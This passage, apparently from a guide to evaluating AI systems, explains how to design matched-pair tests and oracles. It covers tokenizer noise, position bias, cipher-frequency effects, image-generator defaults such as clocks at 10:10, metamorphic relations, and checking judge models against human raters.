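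Testers can't isolate a tokenizer's effect by comparing commercial models, since these differ in almost everything. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, mix of training data and starting values but different existing tokenizers. They asked easy questions, such as the capital of France, in five languages. Native speakers then changed the questions in ways that real users might, with typing errors, missing accents or decorative characters. These are invariance tests. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy,

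(A_original − A_changed) / A_original,

so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25.

The average drop ranged from 0.17 with the tokenizer TokenMonster to 0.27 with Tekken. Decorative characters, such as letters in circles, caused the largest average drop, 0.53. The drop was only 0.11 for the model with the XGLM tokenizer, which turns such characters into plain letters before the model receives them. But this conversion also means the model can't reproduce the decorative characters when a user wants them.

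Model size made only a small difference. Three models with the same tokenizer and 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. Much larger industrial models did only modestly better. Developers who adopt a new tokenizer should therefore rerun such tests even if the new model is bigger. They should test every language they support, because noise such as typing errors did more damage outside English. TokSuite's results don't show which feature of a tokenizer to choose, since the 14 tokenizers differ in several ways at once.

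### Position and length

When a language model calculates the next token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews evidence that tokens near the start and end of the input get high weights even when they are irrelevant. The weights add up to one, so adding text can leave less weight for the relevant passage. This predicts that a model will miss facts in the middle of a long input, and miss more of them as the input grows.

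*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of position by giving models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short documents, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers changed only that document's position. Accuracy was usually highest when the document came first or last, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle.

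They also ran two controls. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, with no documents, and 88.3% with only the right document. Its worst results with 20 and 30 documents were below 56.1%, so in those cases it did worse with the documents than without them.

That model is long out of date. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 documents and newer models. Without reasoning, the gap between the best and worst positions in English was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points. Reasoning made results still more even across positions for the two DeepSeek models tested.

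The improvement may be smaller than it looks from these figures. Liu and colleagues filled the input with the passages a search system ranked most relevant to the question, whereas Li and colleagues used unrelated documents chosen at random, which a model can probably ignore more easily.

A harder task still reveals large gaps in some newer models. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of other text, and varied the text and its length separately. When the other text was 64,000 tokens of solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100% and 68%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 showed almost no gap in this condition, but all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points when the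 surrounding problems were unsolved.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle of an 8,000-token input and added a copy at the end. All nine models then came within 4 points of their usual score for the end position, so the surrounding text had not stopped them from solving the problem. Models may do worse on the middle position because they give it little attention, or because the input doesn't make clear which of several unsolved problems the user wants solved. A copy at the end would help in either case. The errors give the second explanation some support, because among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers for the middle position matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% for the end position. A tester could separate the two explanations by labelling the target problem and ending every input with an instruction to solve the problem with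 that label.

The pattern also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for long documents, found the usual weakness in the middle when models filled in missing words or paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when they filled in a missing sentence. The researchers attribute this to shallow clues in the neighbouring text.

Some models that do well on short inputs still have difficulty with very long ones. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a compilation from March, reports results for a test in which models retrieve one of several similar items from a long text. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs between 512,000 and a million. Both models now have successors. The compilation notes that GPT-5.2 had looked almost perfect, but its input limit was 256,000 tokens, so nobody could test it on longer inputs. Raising the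 limit is a design change, so the model needs a new test at the new lengths.

Testers can test their own product by placing the same fact at five positions in documents of three lengths. They should use the kind of document customers upload, and include a version without the fact to find out how often the model answers from its training data.

### Writing from left to right

Most language models can't change a token after generating it. If a prompt asks for the answer before the explanation, the model has to commit to an answer before it has written any reasoning. We would therefore expect it to be wrong more often than when it explains first, and some of its explanations to defend the wrong answer.

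The matched pair is two versions of a prompt that differ only in whether they ask for the working or the answer first. To check that the working itself helps, and not just the extra tokens, the tester can add a third version in which the model writes an unrelated paragraph of similar length before it answers.

Li and colleagues compared direct answers with answers after reasoning on a large set of multiple-choice questions. They moved the correct option from A to D and measured how much accuracy changed. When DeepSeek-V4 had to name an option immediately, its accuracy differed by 8.1 points between the best and worst positions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced this gap to 1.5 points, but GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6.

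A model that writes text in order should also have trouble when the beginning depends on the end. A tester could ask for one paragraph that opens by stating its word count and another that closes with it, and compare the two. Asking the model to count the words in a finished paragraph is a suitable control, because a model that can't do this would fail both versions.

Reasoning weakens all these predictions, because the model can write a draft, count its words and correct it before the visible answer begins. Whether the answer or the explanation comes first should then matter much less. Some newer language models use diffusion and fill in a passage in a different order, so testers can't assume that the predictions apply to them.

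### Three tests for image generators

Many image generators use CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, as a text encoder. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1-dev among them. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a prompt, which suggests that objects mentioned late in a long prompt will be missing from the picture.

To test this, the tester writes a garden description longer than 77 tokens and puts "a red umbrella" at the start in one version and at the end in the other, using the same seeds for both. Generators might leave out details at the end of any prompt, so the tester also runs the same pair with a short description as a control. Suppose that with the long description, the umbrella appears in 18 of 20 pictures when it comes first and 3 when it comes last, while with the short description it appears in 18 and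 16. Moving the umbrella to the end lowers how often it appears by 75 percentage points in the long prompt and 10 in the short one, so a general tendency to leave out final details doesn't explain the other 65 points.

A hard limit also predicts a sudden loss. The image should include the umbrella if the prompt mentions it just before the cutoff, and omit it if the mention comes just after. A general weakness with long prompts would instead cause a gradual decline. CLIP's limit alone does not determine what the whole system will do, because some generators combine CLIP with a second encoder that reads further, and these may still draw the umbrella.

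Another weakness is in attribute binding, which means giving each colour, material or other attribute to the right object. If the encoder's lists of numbers capture which words are in the prompt better than which words belong together, the generator may swap the objects' colours. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a brown dog with a black cat and a black dog with a brown cat. The two prompts contain the same words, so a generator must use word order to get both right.

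A tester should count the pair as passed only if both pictures are correct. A generator that gave the two colours to the animals at random would get each picture right half the time and both right only a quarter of the time. A generator that always drew black cats would get one picture right every time but never pass the pair. Prompts for each animal alone, such as "a brown cat", serve as a control, since a generator that can't draw a brown cat would fail the pair for a different reason.

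Many image products use a prompt rewriter to add detail to the user's request. Kamath and colleagues had people judge whether pictures matched 553 simple prompts. Rewriting the prompts raised Flux.1-dev's score from 73.1% to 95.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's from 93.1% to 96.7%. Testing the generator alone can therefore badly underestimate how well the product follows prompts.

A rewriter can also change what the user asked for. It might add people to an empty street or turn a deliberately plain drawing into a detailed one. It can even cause the encoder problem by making the prompt too long for CLIP. Kamath and colleagues found that this happened to many rewritten prompts, although the text cut off mostly described style.

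The tester should run the same prompts and seeds with the rewriter on and off, and save every rewritten prompt. If the user asked for an empty street and the rewritten prompt mentions a crowd, the rewriter is at fault. If the rewritten prompt still asks for an empty street but the picture shows a crowd, the fault is in a later component. The tester should then feed the saved text directly to the generator with several seeds, because the rewriter may produce different text each time it runs.

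## What do the training task and training data suggest testing?

Testers can also predict failures from how a model was trained. Most language models first learn to predict the next token in text, mainly from the internet. Later training teaches them to follow instructions and teaches many recent models to reason before answering. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that learning to predict text still shapes how a model handles other tasks. A system trained to produce likely text should make more mistakes when the task, the input or the right answer is unlikely, even when likelihood is irrelevant to the task.

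### Why likelihood can matter in an exact task

When someone decodes a secret message, only one sentence is right, however odd it is. Suppose the message reads "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" A model trained on prediction favours the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

P(input | output) is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and P(output) is how likely that answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong sentence has a fit of zero, so the likelihood of the text makes no difference. A model that has learned the code imperfectly gives "own", a wrong answer, a fit above zero. If the fit is 0.9 for "owl" and 0.05 for "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as likely at the end of this sentence, the model will prefer "own" by about 56 to 1. McCoy and colleagues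 claim only that models' mistakes should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

GPT-4 did write "own". The sentence comes from a test in which the researchers replaced one word in each sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling. Both models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave the expected word more often than the odd but correct one. This supports the argument better than a low score alone would, because the argument predicts which wrong answer the models will give.

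Rare tasks should be harder because the model has been trained on them less. The likelihood of the input should matter less than the likelihood of the answer, because the input's likelihood affects performance only when the model depends on having seen that input in training.

### The cipher test

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z back to A. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" People use this shift online to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. In C4, a large public collection of web text, a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12. Undoing either shift takes the same steps, so the two tasks form a matched pair that differs in how common they are.

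McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices and encoded them with each of the 25 possible shifts. They told GPT-4 which shift they had used, showed it an example and asked it to decode the sentence. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts. The three exceptions are also the most common shifts in C4. A shift of 1 is the usual textbook example, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. Difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 decoded most sentences with shifts of 1 and 3 but only 2% with a shift of 2.

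To test the effect of the answer's likelihood, the researchers kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, producing sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of these sentences to make a third, even less likely set. They used GPT-2, an older open model, to confirm that the answers differed in likelihood across the sets while the coded inputs were about equally likely. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

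A sorting test shows how a control can rule out another explanation. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. The gap could arise because alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as its reverse, or because sorting in reverse is harder. Number sorting can separate the two explanations, since ascending and descending order appear in C4 about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Accuracy therefore followed how common the task was, and reversing the order by itself barely lowered accuracy.

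These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023, and they were never meant as limits on what a model can do. In the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to five models and stressed that they were claiming only that some tasks are harder for models than others. A simple prompt is good enough to test that claim, as long as both tasks being compared use the same one.

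### Does the effect survive in newer models?

The researchers repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model did much better than GPT-4, but both were more accurate when the correct answer was more likely.

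In the first tests of o1, the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared across five pairs, but o1 scored close to 100% on several of them, which left little room for a difference. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical than at reverse order. With unlikely sentences, it also did better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 12.

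A model may need much more reasoning for one task than another even when its scores are nearly the same. OpenAI's o1 scored 100% when making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Testers should therefore record token use as well as accuracy, and make the cases harder once a model gets nearly everything right.

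In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested later models on all 25 shifts, with 25 coded words for each. When told to work step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2% of the words, GPT-4o 79.5% and the reasoning model o3-mini 98.4% at its highest effort. With a different prompting method, o3-mini's score at the same effort fell to 24.6%, which the researchers attribute to answers in the wrong format. A tester who looked only at the scores could have mistaken the drop for trouble with ciphers. All the words were common, so the experiment doesn't show how these models handle unlikely answers.

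The strongest current models can do much more than undo a known shift. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier on Security, September 2026) covers a far harder problem. In an informal check by Invent with Python (2026), Gemini 3 Pro recognised a shift of 13 without help and read the message. That check used the most common shift and an ordinary sentence, the easiest combination for a model trained on web text. Neither result shows whether likelihood still matters. A tester could find out by using shifts of 13 and 12, each with ordinary and shuffled sentences, and comparing the four scores.

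The effect may shrink as models grow. *Embers of Autoregression* compares existing tasks, which may differ in more than how common they are. For *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers trained models and changed only how often a task appeared in the training data. Models learned the frequent tasks first, and larger models learned rare tasks much better than smaller ones. A company that replaces a large model with a small one to save money should therefore retest the rare tasks first.

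Few customers need a cipher decoded, but many need exact answers that happen to be unusual. Suppose an assistant extracts payment terms from contracts. A tester can give it two copies of a contract that differ only in the payment deadline, 30 days in one and 37 in the other. If the assistant sometimes reports 30 days for both but never 37 for both, it is probably replacing the unusual number with the usual one. The same test works for rare surnames, odd quantities in recipes and quotations that contain mistakes. Whether the replacement is a failure depends on the task, because a user who wants a text proofread would want the model to correct "owl" to "own".

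### Rare things in pictures

Image models learn from captioned pictures, so they should do worse on things that rarely appear in those pictures. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on 10 versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and 24 image generators.

They first collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 existing test sets. To count how often each one appeared in the training data, they searched the captions for the word and used an image-tagging model to look for the thing in the picture. A picture counted only if both searches found the concept. Checking both matters because captions are unreliable. In the five training sets they examined, the picture and caption shared no concept in 5% to 36% of pairs.

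Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. If n is the number of training pictures that contain a concept, the relation is roughly

score = a + b log₁₀(n),

where a and b depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in pictures therefore adds the same number of points. If a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after 1,000 pictures and 50% after 10,000, it would need about 100,000 to reach 60%. Most concepts are far from such numbers, since over two-thirds of them hardly appeared in the training data.

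Models might do well on common concepts only because the training data are more likely to contain pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on a set of 200 million pictures minus the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. Its scores were much lower, but they still rose with the number of times a concept appeared in the training data. The relation also held for models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions.

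The evidence is less direct for image generators because the main result uses an automatic score for how attractive a picture is, and an attractive picture can still show the wrong bird. The researchers report similar trends for human ratings and for automatic measures of whether the picture matches the prompt.

They then built a test set, "Let It Wag!", from the 290 rarest concepts across the training sets, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. It has 130,000 pictures, spread evenly over the concepts. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard set of everyday and specialised categories. The gap was up to 20 percentage points, and was smaller for the more capable models. Three image generators often drew the wrong thing when asked for rare concepts, and misinterpreted some, such as the ocarina, a small wind instrument.

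Rarity may not explain the whole gap. A wormsnake looks much like other small snakes, so it would be hard to identify even if photographs of it were common. The generators are also several years old. To test a current one, a tester could ask for "an ocarina on a wooden table" and "a trumpet on a wooden table" with the same seeds. As a control, the tester could describe the ocarina without naming it, as an egg-shaped clay flute with finger holes. If the generator draws the described object correctly but not the named one, it can produce the shape but has not learned the name.

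### Clocks stuck at ten past ten

Image generators can also get a common object wrong if photographs nearly always show it the same way. Advertisements for watches usually set the hands to 10:10. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested how far image generators repeat this when a user asks for another time. Clocks suit this test because a tester can check the time from the angles of the two hands, without making a judgement of taste.

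Every picture was to show three identical clocks, either wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks. The target times were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and their order changed between rounds so that position in the picture would not affect the comparison. The description of the clocks stayed the same, and only the request about the time varied:

- no time at all
- the three times in digits
- the position of each hand in words, such as "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3"
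- the same words together with a simple drawing of the three dials.

Two AI models read the clocks without being told which generator or request had produced them. A third model settled most disagreements, and Cazzaniga decided the remaining 20 of 5,385 dials. A clock passed if the minute hand was within five minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 hours.

With no time in the prompt, 67% of the pictures from 52 models had all three clocks at 10:10. Cazzaniga ran all four requests on the 20 current models:

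| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | no target | 69% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 2% |

Two models could not accept the drawing, so the last row covers only the other 18 models. On these 18, the drawing raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 percentage points over digits, with a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 45. Describing the hands in words gave no measurable improvement over digits. Twelve of the models were also available on another platform, where the results followed the same order, with 54% for digits, 50% for words and 81% for the drawing.

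Few of the individual models performed close to the average. With digits, 43% of single clocks were correct. If each clock had the same independent chance, only about 8% of pictures would have all three right, but 34% did, so correct clocks must cluster in the same pictures. Two models, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, got every requested time right on both platforms without needing the drawing. Nano Banana 2.1 and the Pro and Flash versions of Seedream 5 nearly matched them. Eleven of the 20 models didn't produce a single fully correct picture from digits, but two of them, MAI Image 2.5 and Seedream 5 Lite, got all nine pictures right with the drawing.

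Each model made only nine pictures per request on the main platform, so small differences between models mean little. People also need to check the readings. The two AI readers agreed on 96% of the dials in the main study, but they could have made the same mistakes, and nobody has yet checked a random sample of the dials they agreed on.

### A strong habit or a missing ability?

Cazzaniga calls it plausible that advertising photographs explain these failures, but points out that the study does not test this. The drawing may also have helped because some models copied its flat, simple style, which could make the clocks easier to draw or read.

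The results for individual models also suggest that a habit of drawing 10:10 does not fully explain why models get requested times wrong. When the prompt gave no time, Seedream 5 Pro set 24 of 27 clocks to 10:10, but it drew every time correctly when the prompt gave the time in digits. Ideogram 4.5 set only 6 of 27 clocks to 10:10 without a requested time, yet none of its nine pictures was fully correct when the time was given in digits.

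Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, found evidence of a more general weakness with angles. They prompted four open generators for clocks showing 48 different times and allowed an error of only 6 degrees for each hand, which is one minute for the minute hand. Fewer than 1% of the clocks passed. When prompted for part of a round object, such as 25% of a pizza, the same models came within a tenth of the requested fraction only about 20% of the time. A generator that always drew half the object would have scored 21%.

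They then trained one of the generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1, further on about 10,000 clocks, among which 10:10 was less common than the average time. With the time written in the prompt, it still scored below 1%. When they supplied the angles as numbers through a new component, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which program read the clocks. The main obstacle in this generator therefore seems to be turning words into angles. This evidence is limited because Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an old model and a little extra training may not undo a tendency learned during much longer training.

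A tester can separate the two causes by asking for the same angles on something with no customary position, such as a plain round gauge with two pointers. If a generator gets the angles right on the gauge but not on a clock, the likely cause is its tendency to draw clock hands in their customary position. If it gets both wrong, it probably can't turn the request into angles.

Cazzaniga names the full wine glass as another well-known default. Photographs usually show wine glasses partly filled, and generators have tended to draw them that way even when the prompt asks for wine up to the brim. Here the matched pair could be the same glass full of wine and full of water, with the same seeds. A generator that fills the glass with water but not with wine can draw a full glass, so the problem lies in what it has learned about wine. (Habits in how generators depict different groups of people need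 tests of their own.)

Worked examples are another way to tell whether a model fails out of habit or lacks the ability. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them with models that answer questions about pictures. When shown a peacock with three legs, such a model often answers that there are two. The researchers put pictures of other animals, along with the correct leg counts, in the prompt before the question. These examples should help a model that can count legs but defaults to the usual number for birds, and make no difference to one that can't count them.

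Across five kinds of task, including colours and the shapes of road signs, 16 examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Learning the answer format would have helped with both kinds, so it may not explain the difference, although the ordinary pictures left less room for improvement. With the examples, a smaller version of the model gained 32.6 points when counting the legs of altered animals but lost 7 points on ordinary ones. Testers should include both kinds of picture, or they may mistake a new tendency to give unusual answers for better use of the picture.

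### When the training data are secret

Companies seldom publish the data behind their commercial models, so testers have to estimate what was common in it. They can search an open collection, as McCoy and colleagues did with C4. Udandarao and colleagues found some support for this approach. Counts of the same concepts in four public image collections correlated at 0.63 to 0.97, so collections gathered from the web in different ways can resemble one another closely.

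Such counts can still wrongly predict which version of a task a model does best. Among shift ciphers, a shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3, possibly because its training data held more articles explaining ciphers and fewer forum posts than C4. A search also finds mentions of a task more easily than examples of it. C4 mentions descending order about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, but writers probably use ascending order far more often without naming it. Web collections also don't show what a company added in later training, such as thousands of practice problems.

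Web counts, the numbers of results that search engines report, are quicker to get but less reliable. They are rough estimates, and they reflect the web today, which may differ from the web when the company collected its data. Publicity about a failure can also distort them. Journalists have written about AI clocks stuck at 10:10, so a search for that time now also finds some pages about the failure.

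An open model can estimate how likely a sentence is. The tester adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn:

log P(sentence) = Σ_t log p(token_t | earlier tokens).

Every extra token lowers a sentence's total probability, so a long ordinary sentence can score below a short strange one. This is why McCoy and colleagues replaced words only with others of the same length. The open model's training data may also differ from those of the model under test, and it can assign high probability to odd text. Chen, Huang and Chen took their words from the group that GPT-2 rated most likely, which included "choosed". A sentence's probability is also a poor measure of how common a task is. Shuffled words are unlikely text, but exercises that ask students to unscramble them may be common.

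*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's preferences directly. The researchers gave two small open models random strings of letters, presented them as coded messages and asked which alphabet shift had produced them. The strings had no hidden meaning, so no shift fitted better than another. Any steady preference therefore had to come from the model. A preference for 3 could reflect Caesar's cipher, which shifts letters by 3, or a general tendency to answer "3". To tell these apart, a tester could ask the same model for a random number from 0 to 25.

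Even an exact count of a task's training examples would leave out how they were spaced. In the experiments in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, some models received a task's examples at short intervals, while others received them in larger groups with longer gaps. The total number of examples was the same, but the models with longer gaps learned the task less well. Small differences in frequency are therefore a poor basis for a prediction. Comparing tasks whose frequencies differ by a factor of 100 is safer, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five will still put them in the right order.

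Testers can also avoid the estimate by generating tasks at random. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) does this with artificial languages, each defined by a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a few states. There are only 78,786 machines with three states, so some of their languages may have appeared in training data, but a random choice doesn't favour well-known ones. The number of languages grows exponentially with the number of states, and with enough states most of them can't have appeared in any training set. This also reduces contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. But hardly any user will ask for such a task, so the results show how well a model handles unfamiliar rules, not how often it will fail in ordinary use.

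## How is an output graded when many answers are acceptable?

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer complaints. For each complaint, the model must return the order number, a refund amount and a short message to the customer, all in a fixed format. The shop's rules allow only one refund amount, but thousands of different messages would be acceptable. No single oracle suits both, so the tester combines several. This table lists the main kinds, roughly from the strictest to the loosest:

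| Oracle | What it can catch | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a stored answer | A refund of £20 when the rules give £25 | Rejects every good message except the stored one |
| Running code that the model wrote | Code that crashes or returns a wrong result | Faults that no test looks for |
| Property check by a program | A missing order number, or a message over 100 words | A rude or false message that meets every condition |
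| Metamorphic relation | A refund that changes when only the customer's name does | The same mistake in both outputs |
| Rubric, a written list of criteria for a person or model to apply | A message that doesn't say when the money will arrive | Faults that the rubric's writer did not foresee |
| Judge model that gives an overall score | A confusing or unhelpful message | Mistakes that the judge model can't recognise |
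| Pairwise preference, a choice of the better of two outputs | Small differences between two versions | Faults that both versions share |
| Human raters | Tone, implications and unexpected faults | Faults that take expertise or long checking to find |

The tester can run the strict checks first and send only the replies that pass to a judge model or a person. This saves money and prevents a reply with the wrong refund from getting a good grade because its message is charming.

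Code is easier to grade than most open-ended output. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that code either compiles or doesn't, and either passes its tests or fails them. Two very different programs can therefore both be graded as correct, although the grade is only as reliable as the tests.

For ordinary text, the tester can often turn part of a vague requirement into a property that a program can check. For example, "Don't invent details" could become "every date and amount in the message appears in the order record". This check will catch an invented delivery date, but it will miss a real date in the wrong place, such as the order date given as the delivery date.

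### One run or ten

Dobslaw and colleagues propose an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts of an atomic oracle that judges one run at a time. How to combine them depends on the property being tested. Suppose the tester runs the system on the same complaint ten times and one reply breaks the required format. The test should fail, because the program that reads the replies can't use that reply. If one reply is a little curt and the other nine are polite, the test can reasonably pass. Dobslaw and colleagues suggest that a soft requirement such as politeness could need only a majority of runs to meet it.

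If a model is impolite in 20% of its replies, at least six out of ten will still be polite 97% of the time, so the model will usually pass a majority rule. This leniency may be acceptable for a curt tone but not for insults. The tester could therefore split politeness into "contains no insult", which fails on one violation, and "sounds courteous", which needs a majority.

If one violation fails the whole test, the atomic oracle must be accurate, because a single false alarm will also fail it. If a judge model wrongly flags 2% of good replies, a set of ten good replies will fail 18% of the time. Ten runs can also miss a rare fault. A system that breaks the format in 5% of its replies will pass ten runs about 60% of the time.

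Averaging over many inputs does not replace repeated runs. A politeness score of 70% could mean that the model always replies impolitely to three complaints in ten, or that it replies impolitely to every complaint three times in ten. In the first case, developers can investigate those particular complaints.

### A metamorphic relation for text

A metamorphic relation lets a tester find mistakes without knowing the right answer. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication between inputs x₁ and x₂ and the system's outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂):

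x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁ ⇒ f(x₁) = f(x₂).

Cho and colleagues applied it to a task in which a model reads a statement, the premise, and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In one case, the premise was about a man playing, and the second statement described him as performing. GPT-4 answered "neutral", meaning neither. Their program then paraphrased the premise and resubmitted the otherwise unchanged prompt. This time GPT-4 answered that the second statement followed.

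At least one answer had to be wrong, so the program could report a failure without identifying which. The first was right, since the man could have been playing at home. If GPT-4 had given the wrong answer both times, the test would have passed.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models of the time. On average, 18% of the tests reported a failure. They checked 937 of these reports by hand and found only about 60% were real. If that share holds for the rest, the models really failed about 11% of the tests.

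Many of the false alarms came from the ambiguity of language. A paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, and two different answers can both be acceptable. The tester also has to decide whether free-text outputs mean the same thing, and that decision can be wrong too. Cho and colleagues used an automatic similarity score for this. The shop's tester can avoid comparing free text by checking only the refund amounts against each other.

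Stored answers caught more faults than the relations did, although the relations found some that the stored answers missed. Relations take less work to use, since one relation works on any number of unlabelled inputs. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations for a particular product and tracking how their failure rates change with each new model or prompt. False alarms matter less for this purpose if their rate stays about the same between versions.

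### A metamorphic relation for images

"There is a cat and a dog" means the same as "There is a dog and a cat", so an image generator should draw the same animals for both. *MetaLogic* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to test generators. Its program creates one picture from each prompt and sends both to Florence-2, a model that finds and labels objects. The pair passes if both pictures contain the same kinds of object in the same numbers, even if the cats and backgrounds look completely different. For prompts that specify where things should be, the program also compares the objects' positions.

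Flux.1-dev failed on 59% of 800 prompt pairs, and DALL-E 3 failed on 71%. Both are old models, and many of the prompts were odd, such as "It is not true that there is not a cat". On prompts that simply joined objects with "and", Flux failed 21% of the time. Shen and colleagues inspected samples of the failed pairs and found that about 90% of the sampled pairs really did differ.

The two pictures may differ by chance rather than because of word order. If a generator leaves the cat out of 10% of its pictures regardless of word order, then in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) only one picture will have a cat. To measure the effect of word order, the tester should also compare pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds, and subtract the failure rate of those comparisons.

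The method doesn't work when a prompt allows a choice. The prompt "a cat or a dog" permits a picture of either animal, so a perfect generator that chose at random would fail the test half the time. A property check for at least one of the two animals suits this prompt better. Shen and colleagues instead put the same pair of animals on both sides of the "or", which makes the pictures comparable but removes the choice that "or" normally expresses.

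The tester also has to check that the two prompts are equivalent. One of Shen and colleagues' printed templates would pair "a cat and two dogs" with "two cats and a dog", although their text gives a correct example. A generator that followed both prompts perfectly would fail on that pair.

### Checking a judge model against people

When no program can apply a criterion, testers often give the prompt, the output and a rubric to a judge model. The rubric for the shop's message might contain the questions "Does it address the customer's actual complaint?" and "Does it say what will happen next?" Separate yes-or-no questions are easier to check than one score out of ten, because a person can see which answer was wrong. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends also allowing the answer "unknown", so that the judge model doesn't have to answer yes or no when it lacks evidence.

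To validate a judge model, the tester has people grade a sample of outputs without seeing the model's verdicts, then compares their grades with those verdicts. People don't always agree with one another, so the natural standard for the judge is how often they do. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

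A high agreement rate can still hide a useless judge model. If 90 of 100 replies are good, one that approves everything will agree with people 90% of the time without finding a single bad reply. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side approves. In the example both are 0.9, so kappa is zero. The tester should also report how many bad outputs the judge model accepts and how many good ones it rejects, since one error may do much more harm than the other.

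### Order, length and a model's own style

Judge models can also favour features unrelated to quality. A tester can detect order bias by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends averaging the two results. To detect length bias, a tester can use two answers that match except that one contains extra sentences that add nothing. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) measured both biases in judge models that read text and images, and found the models even more vulnerable to length than to order.

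*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how judge models and people rated the wordiness of answers. The judge models' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words or characters, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People seem to consider more than length, perhaps such as whether the extra words are useful. Using several judge models can reduce the effect of random differences between them but doesn't remove a bias they all share.

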